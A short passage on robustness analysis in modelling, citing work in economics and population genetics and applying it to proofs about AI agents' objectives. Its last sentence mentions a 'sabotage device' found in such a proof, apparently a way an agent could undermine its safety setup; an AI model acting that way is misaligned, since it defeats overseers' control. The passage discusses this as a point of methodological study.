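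Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend robustness analysis in economics, where modellers often replace one set of unrealistic assumptions with another. Some of a model's assumptions describe the mechanism of interest, and others only make the mathematics manageable. If a result survives when modellers replace the second kind, it is less likely to be a by-product of them. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* describes a continuing dispute over whether this counts as confirmation. Weisberg holds that it does not by itself, and that modellers also need more basic evidence. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* (2006) argues that robustness analysis in that field is a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

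The defence works for assumptions that someone has varied. It cannot support an assumption that every model shares, such as that the agent has the intended objectives, which needs evidence from trained systems. But looking for assumptions to drop can be useful even when the proof fails without them. Holtman discovered the sabotage device by asking why one of the proof's conditions was necessary.
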